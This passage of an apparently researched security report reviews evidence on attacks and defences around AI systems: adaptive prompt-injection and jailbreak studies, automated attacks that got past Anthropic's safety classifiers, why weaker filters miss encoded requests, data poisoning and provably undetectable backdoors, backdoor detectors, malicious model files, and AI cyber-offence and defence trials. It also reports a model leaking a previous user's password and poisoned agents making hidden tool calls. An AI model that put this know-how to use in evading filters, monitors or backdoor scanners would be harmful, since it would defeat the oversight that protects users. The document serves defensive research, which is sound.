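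People were still better attackers than the rewriting program. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded 69% of the time. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded 75% of the time.

Earlier the same year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that a defence's results against fixed attacks predict very little about how it will do against someone who studies it. They are weaker evidence about the best available filters, because three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers built on BERT, an old and fairly simple language model.

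### What attackers learn from each refusal

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tracks attacks over repeated attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does a job, such as assessing a supplier or answering support tickets, while an attacking model controls part of the text the defender reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

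| Rounds allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests the attacker won | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

After 15 rounds, attackers had beaten Opus in 7.9% of contests, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%, and the rate was still rising. (The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference site gives slightly higher figures, which a later version revised.) A test that stopped after one attempt would have measured a rate of 1% or less for all three.

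Extra tries alone don't explain the rise, because fifteen independent tries at 0.3% each would produce at least one success about 5% of the time. Attackers also learn from refusals. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36 with the same number of tries.

Defenders can learn from earlier attempts too. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier rounds, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. They fell further, to 8 of 54, when the attacker's instructions were rewritten for a defender with memory. The samples are small, and memory didn't help everywhere. Opus gave away a previous user's password in all six contests, with or without memory, when the attacker had its original instructions.

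Simple changes also helped with some weaknesses. One added paragraph instructed the defender to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. This cut the attacker's wins from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, wins fell from 23 out of 90 to none. The added paragraph did not help with the leaked password.

Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which 20 teams built defences around one small open model. Attackers beat the organisers' basic version in 29.6% of contests, but beat one team's entry in only 8.5%. In separate tests, that team's defence gave acceptable answers to 97.8% of ordinary requests on the first try, about the same as the basic version. The records don't show whether both tests used the same version of the entry. The attackers also hadn't built their programs for that particular defence, so the test was less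 severe than the one Nasr and colleagues set. Still, the results suggest that defenders can make attacks much harder without making a model noticeably less useful.

### The strongest filters

Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic's safeguards are the best documented of these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of harmful and allowed content. When a new threat appears, developers can change the list and generate new training data.

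In a public trial of the classifiers that offered cash rewards, people spent about 3,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all eight dangerous questions. Four people got answers to all eight, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak. However, the classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

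In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce both kinds of overhead and close the gaps that further testing had found. They first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which was harder to beat but used 50% more compute. They then added a lighter classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

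In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As the protected model processes each piece of text, it produces a long list of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe is almost free. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per piece of text, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and for those exchanges

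final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the small classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe and the small classifier did, so combining the two classifiers added less. Lohn's argument about layered detectors depends on this independence between their errors.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

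| System | Computing cost (two-classifier system = 100) | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. If the original 23% overhead also applied to the two-classifier system in the table, the final version would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The often-quoted 40-fold reduction is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier, and the reduction relative to the two-classifier system is nearer 29-fold. Refusals fell by less than the headline comparison with 0.38% suggests, because the rebuilt two-classifier system already had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

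The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours' work, and no universal ones. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks. At that rate, testers would still find one or none by chance about 12% of the time, even if the attempts were independent. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

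The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards across developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put this at 10 minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. The improvement applies to only some requests. In one comparison, jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The improvement also depends on the developer. Davies said that some developers' newest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took about five hours.

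More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credited the gains to deliberate investment by developers. That is encouraging for defenders who invest, but seven hours is only one working day for an expert, and the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Automation then made expert attacks on these filters cheap to run. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the filter flagged each query. The attack found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, with 660,000 queries costing $330. It also beat the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5, with 800,000 queries costing $210. The attack took months to develop, and the researchers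 withheld some details. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who would struggle to reproduce this work.

Six months later, the same type of attack still got past updated filters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) scored it with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, on 25 harmful biology prompts and three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks got through, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

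### Why a weaker filter can't catch everything

There is a theoretical reason to expect some gaps. Suppose a model can decode a message that its filter, which has less computing power, can't. An attacker can then send a harmful request in that code. To the filter, it looks the same as a harmless request in the same code, so the filter has to block both or let both through. More training examples don't help, because the filter still lacks the computing power to decode the message. Developers want filters to use much less computing power than the models they protect, so this argument applies to most filters.

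The argument leaves defenders several options. They can block whatever the filter can't read, which does little harm if few honest users send such text. They can run a stronger filter on a small share of the traffic, as Anthropic does. A probe may also avoid the problem, because it reads the protected model's internal numbers. If the model has decoded the request, the probe might detect the result without decoding anything itself.

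It also proves only that some disguised request will get through, not that attackers can find one easily or that the model will answer it well. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that relied on disguise to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Defenders can't count on such a drop, though, because the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers barely reduced the models' performance.

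### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Defenders against prompt injection can also restrict what any text can make the system do, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. In CaMeL, for example, a 2025 design, the system plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside material, and that material can't add steps to the plan.

An employee asks the company assistant from the start of this report to summarise the morning's email and open a ticket for each complaint. The system plans to read the inbox, write a summary and open tickets. One email contains a hidden instruction to send a confidential document to a stranger. Sending a document isn't in the plan, so the assistant doesn't do it, however well the attacker has worded the instruction.

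Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Their finding that adaptive attackers broke all 12 defences therefore doesn't extend to these designs. This fits Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention over detection.

The approach makes the assistant less useful, to a degree Nasr and colleagues describe as noticeable. The assistant can't follow a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the plan would depend on the email. The more a company wants an agent to react to what it reads, the less of the agent's behaviour the company can fix in advance. An injected instruction can also still do harm within the plan. If the plan includes paying an invoice, a false account number in the invoice may be enough to misdirect the payment. Restrictions on where data can go help with this, but somebody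 has to write them.

### Why a broken defence may still keep up

Attackers eventually broke nearly every defence they tried in these tests, but that doesn't show that defenders can't keep pace. In most of the tests, the attacker studies a fixed defence, tries again after each failure and faces no consequences for being caught. In deployment, a provider can close accounts and change its filters while an attack is going on.

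This matters most for attacks that need many tries. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans and acknowledge that an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated flags. They conclude that providers need to monitor batches of queries as well as single ones.

This example uses invented numbers, except for the 0.05% refusal rate and the attack's size and cost. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, an honest user who sends 1,000 gets 0.5 flags on average, and the chance of 10 or more is below one in a billion if flags are independent. A provider could therefore close accounts at the tenth flag and rarely close an honest user's account. If half of the attack's 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts. At $1 an account, the attack's cost would rise from $330 to over $33,000.

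Real flags aren't independent, and a virologist could easily collect ten flags in a week, so a provider would have to review some accounts by hand. Attackers can also spread their queries, steal accounts or find methods that need fewer tries. But monitoring across queries can make an attack a hundred times more expensive without improving the filter. Providers already ban accounts when they discover misuse campaigns, though none of these tests measured how soon a provider would have banned the attacker.

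The tests also did not measure how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak once it is known. If fixes take a week and one expert can find a new universal jailbreak in seven hours, the developer falls behind unless each fix stops a whole family of attacks. For about six months, the filters alone were not a good defense against the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, though account monitoring may have stopped people from using it.

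Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks exactly as recorded. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. This suggests that an attacker can reuse a successful attack while the defence stays the same, but may have to start again when it changes. Changing the model did not always help, since attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 72% of trials.

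Account bans help much less when attackers can test their attacks privately. Anyone trying to jailbreak a closed model has to send every attempt through its provider. But if a company builds its assistant from a public model and a public detector, an attacker can download both and practise on them. A few dozen tries were usually enough to get past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, and the company would see only the email that finally worked. Its monitoring would have one chance to catch that email, so the company would need to rely more on limiting what the assistant has permission to do.

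## Controlled tests of detecting tampered data, models and packages

The filter tests assumed that the model behind the filter was sound. An attacker who has tampered with the training data, the weights or the surrounding software may not need to get anything suspicious past a filter. Defenders have one advantage against an attacker who plants a backdoor, because the attacker usually has to commit to it before the buyer decides how to inspect the product, whereas a jailbreaker can study the filter and adjust.

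### Poisoned training data

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

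The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

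The backdoor was a harmless one that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The first three rows of the table show how small a share that is. The other rows are an invented example. They assume that ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens and that a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

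| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in every | 29,000 | 620,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 12,000 | 260,000 |
| Flagged documents that are poisoned | 2% | 0.1% |

The attacker does the same work for both models, but checking the flagged documents by hand would mean reading over 20 times as many for the larger one. Developers can skip that check, because discarding everything the filter flags loses only 0.1% of the harmless text. False alarms therefore matter much less for training data than for packages or users.

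A filter that removed only 60% of the 250 documents would have stopped this attack, because the remaining 100 weren't enough. An attacker who knew the filter's detection rate could plant more, but would need 25,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that caught 99%.

All this depends on the filter detecting the poisoned text. Gibberish is easy to spot, but an attacker who knew about the filter would choose something more like ordinary text. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data, so a filter looking for that prompt would have missed the attack.

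The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples also determined whether an AI agent learned to make hidden tool calls. But when poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger, which should make such a backdoor easier to notice.

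Souly and colleagues didn't show that backdoors planted this early survive the safety training that developers add later. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents, but supplying them doesn't look like the hard part. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of one common training set, about 1,700 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

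### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

If a poisoned document gets past the filter, the developer can still look for the backdoor in the trained model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then poisons it so that it agrees with the user whenever the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". It still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it did before the poisoning.

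A tester with access to a model's weights can do more than guess at trigger phrases. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every efficient test, even one that uses the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly.

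Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h*′ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

P(*D* flags *h*′) − P(*D* flags *h*) ≈ 0

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-positive rate, so every such test does about as well as random guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. A test that tried every possibility could still succeed, but it would take far too long.

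Goldwasser and colleagues gave two constructions. One works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden component that checks small details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, for a valid signature. Without one, the model behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof covers only testers who submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone who examined the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

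The other construction defeats even a tester who sees the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on honest data but tampers with the random numbers it starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer, and not for the large language models that companies download today.

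They also doubted that data poisoning could be undetectable in this strong sense, because known defences find statistical traces of it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit on attackers. It applies when the trigger is a rule covering many possible inputs and the attacker teaches the model this rule only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can then recover the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

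Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and neither did better than chance when it depended on a harder secret.

Before an attack, however, a defender rarely has any examples of the trigger, and recovering a rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after the first incidents, when it could help defenders respond faster by blocking a whole family of triggers at once. The limit it identifies applies to attackers who slip documents into a public dataset, but not to a dishonest model supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

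### How well practical detectors do

The largest test of practical detectors was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 and was run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Teams submitted detectors, and the US standards agency NIST ran them on models the teams hadn't seen, some clean and some with backdoors.

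The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams settled on two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but in one comparison it became less accurate as models grew, probably because a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. One team's weight analysis scored 0.99 on two sets of malware-detecting models, but 0.72 on a third and 0.75 on models that find objects in pictures.

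Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from a model's behaviour. It is slower but was arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models. On models that find objects in pictures, it scored 0.93 and 0.96.

The winning detector for language models was BAIT, which looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each possible first token and checks whether the model continues the same way whatever the prompt. On 125 language models, about half with backdoors, BAIT averaged a score of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. In TrojAI's language-model tests, it scored a perfect 1.00.

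Those tests included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four top detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier test on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors typically lowered scores by under 0.05. But an attacker who can use a trigger many times may not need it to work every time, so they can give up some reliability to avoid detection.

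BAIT also depends on the planted answer being fixed. An attacker who knows this can train the model to produce more variable output, such as insecure code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that poisoning can produce bad code without a trigger, in which case trigger inversion has nothing to reconstruct.

A high AUC can also overstate how well a detector would work in practice. If the scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 72% of tampered models at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 43% at 0.1%. On a site with 2.5 million models, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

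Some of TrojAI's false alarms came from "natural trojans", weaknesses that clean models had learned by accident. A model might associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows showed them in fields. Reese and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes exploit these weaknesses too, so such an alarm may be useful even though nobody tampered with the model.

Teams tuned their detectors to one round's models, so the detectors often did well on those models and worse on models from other rounds. Even changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could affect their performance. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which fits Lohn's point that layers of defence help most when their errors are independent. The programme didn't cover AI agents or models above about seven billion parameters, which leaves out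 the most capable systems.

Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. TrojAI scored removal from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the backdoor was gone and the model had lost no ability. The best entry on one language-model leaderboard scored 0.52.

### Microsoft's scanner and the triggers it may miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that exploits memorisation. Models often memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples, and attackers can hardly avoid this. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly each one produces the unusual outputs and internal patterns typical of a trigger. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it does need the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model.

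*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The result is good enough for a company that checks a few models before use and can investigate any alarm by hand. It is little help in predicting how many false alarms a repository would get if it scanned everything it hosts.

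The scanner works best on fixed phrases, so an attacker who knows about it would use a trigger that depends on context and train the model to ignore similar text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that may help with triggers that involve a theme. The paper examines a model that bypassed its safety training when a request came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method didn't find the lines, but it did point to prompts about playing an archaic character, which could give a human investigator a place to start.

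Probes like the one in Anthropic's filter can also check a running model for backdoors. They have scored above 0.99 in controlled tests of language models trained to misbehave on a trigger, even when the probe's builders didn't know the trigger. In TrojAI, probes trained with known triggers averaged 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

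A probe can also miss a planted trigger because it tests for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless Latin phrase that switched its output from English to French. Probes that identify the language still classified the model's internal state as English through most of its later layers, because the trigger's signal was present in a form they couldn't detect.

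### Malicious files and packages

Malicious code in a model file leaves more definite evidence than a backdoor in the weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild saved data as it loads the file. Some instructions can call functions, which lets pickle save many kinds of object. An attacker can add a call that starts other software, which will run before anyone queries the model.

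A scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them, lists the functions they would call, and can compare these with a list of dangerous functions or a list of safe ones. A list of dangerous functions produces few false alarms, but an attacker needs to find only one harmful function that isn't on it. A list of safe functions, which Trail of Bits uses in its Fickling scanner, restricts an attacker to the listed functions but also flags harmless models with unusual components. Scanners can also fail if they read a damaged or unusual file differently from the program that loads it.

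Code-free file formats avoid most of this, but a package has to contain code. Package scanners look for suspicious combinations of behavior, such as code that runs during installation, reads stored passwords and contacts an unfamiliar server. Some scanners run the package in an isolated environment and watch what it does, though malware can wait or check where it is running before it acts.

An obvious way around these scanners is obfuscation, rewriting code so that it looks different but does the same thing. Montaruli and colleagues trained their PyPI detector on malicious packages they had obfuscated themselves. This made it about 2.5 times as robust to obfuscation and helped it find 10% more obfuscated packages on PyPI, but made it slightly worse at finding ordinary malware. The test was easier than the one Nasr and colleagues set for filters, because nobody kept adjusting the packages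 until they got past this detector.

It is a basic result in computer science that no scanner can work out what every possible program will do. But a registry can refuse or delay packages that its scanner can't analyze. Malicious packages that look normal are harder to catch. For example, a tool for managing cloud accounts has to read credentials and contact servers, so a malicious update may add only a new server for the tool to contact.

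### What signatures and attestations prove

A buyer can check where code came from instead of judging whether it looks malicious. A signature shows that whoever held a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how that person made the file.

To create a provenance attestation, a build service fetches the source code from a named repository, assembles the package and computes its checksum. It then signs a statement linking that checksum to the exact version of the source and the build instructions. The installer checks the signature, compares the checksum with that of the downloaded file and confirms that the repository is the expected one. This last check matters because an attacker can get a valid attestation for a similarly named package built from the attacker's own repository.

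| Attack | Signature | Attestation | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the file after publication | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone builds a package elsewhere and signs it with a stolen key | Misses it | Detects it, if the installer requires an attestation | Detects it |
| An intruder changes the program inside the build service | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if the second build service is clean |
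| The source code is malicious | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

An attestation therefore proves where software came from and how it was built, but not that the people or machines involved can be trusted. In the May 2026 compromise of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, the malicious versions carried valid attestations. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre cite the older case of SolarWinds, where hackers added malicious code to a software update that the company then sent to its customers. Checking that the update came from SolarWinds would not have revealed the malicious code.

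Attestations still make attacks harder, because a stolen publishing password is no longer enough. The attacker has to get into the source repository or the build service, where the defender can monitor logs and other people may notice the change. Attestations also help with recovery, since a company that learns that a build service was compromised can quickly find every package that came from it.

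### What more effort could fix

For files and packages, the gap between attacks and defenses depends mostly on how much effort defenders put in. Safer file formats eliminate one type of attack, and independent rebuilds can reveal a compromised build service. Automatic checks will still miss some malicious source code, but human reviewers can read it, limited mainly by how much time they have.

Defenders also seem able to reduce the problem of poisoned data with effort. Developers can easily discard suspicious text, and Kaneko's result shows a limit on how well an outsider can hide a trigger rule in training labels. But nobody has shown that a filter can recognise well-written poisoned text, and the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

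If constructions like those of Goldwasser and colleagues extend to large language models, even better scanners won't reliably detect backdoors in weights from an untrusted supplier. Goldwasser's team suggests checking the training instead, with a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed method and with random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. For now, this takes the supplier considerably more computation than the training itself. It also works only when the buyer knows how to train the model and is just renting the computers. A company that downloads a finished model usually relies on the supplier's expertise as well.

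The buyer can also try to disrupt the trigger without finding it, by adding random noise to each input. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works. Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

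## Trials of AI as attacker and as defender

Defenders are limited in large part by the time people have for work such as checking alarms and reading source code. AI can take over some of that work, but it can also do the attacker's work. Several groups have measured how well it does each.

### How quickly AI is getting better at attacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses the results to calculate each model's time horizon, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The time horizon would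 grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

The general direction is well supported. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The time horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what models can do. AISI doesn't yet know whether the two newest models mark a faster trend.

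AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one called The Last Ones, the attacker has to steal data from a protected company database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 and completed a second range that no model had solved before.

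*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range once in ten attempts. Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where account bans can't stop them.

On these ranges, the attacking model started with network access, faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The results therefore show how far AI can get without resistance, but not whether a monitoring team would have caught it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, but that finding predates Mythos Preview.

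### When somebody defends the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI attacker against simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could strengthen the machines' settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every target without a defender and none against the best defensive set-up. On a military-style network, it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. On a company network, the defender only limited the damage, slowing the attacker to about a third of its speed and cutting the number of machines it took over by 45%.

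The researchers also tried a smaller defending model on the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did, but it didn't replace the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. This is the clearest evidence in these trials that faster detection can make no difference if the response fails.

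Some of the protection came from strengthening the machines, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. Its lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security tools, and their partner company sells simulated networks, so both companies benefit if customers want AI defenders.

In a more realistic trial, AISI had several models attack a copy of its own cloud platform with the same detection systems as the original. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, chained five steps to reach other users' data, at a cost of under £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI didn't report how soon those alerts came or whether anyone could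 have stopped the attack in time.

There is less evidence about whether AI speeds up the work that follows an alarm. Microsoft researchers reported in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) that companies using its AI security assistant took about 30% less time on average to resolve an incident. Microsoft sells the assistant, and the researchers couldn't rule out other differences between companies that adopted it and those that didn't. Even if the assistant caused the whole difference, a 30% reduction is small next to the yearly growth in attackers' time horizons, although the two measure different things.

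### An attack-and-defence contest

In late 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents attack and defend at the same time (*Cybersecurity AI*). In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. For 15 minutes, one agent on each team defended its own computer while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role.

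| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also keeps the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also keeps every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' lead in the first two rows is statistically significant, but it disappears once they have to keep the service running. Their agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Eleven matches had a winner, but only three were won by capturing a target on the other side's computer. In the rest, the winner had mostly kept its service up for longer.

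The last row looks worse for defenders than it is. Attackers failed to get in 33 times out of 46, but Balassone and colleagues counted a defence as complete only if the defender had also patched a flaw and kept everything running. The comparison in the first two rows looks better for defenders than it is, because a defender can patch one flaw and still lose to an attacker who uses another. Defenders also started with full control of the computer, while attackers had only its network address.

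The result also doesn't show that the two sides are equal. With so few matches, the attackers could be anywhere from 30 percentage points ahead of a complete defence to 4 points behind it. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes left little time for longer attacks. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the tool they tested. But breaking a service harms any defender, and a contest that scored only patches would have missed that harm.

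### Finding flaws has become cheap

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI could find and fix software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. The systems found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost at about $152 per task.

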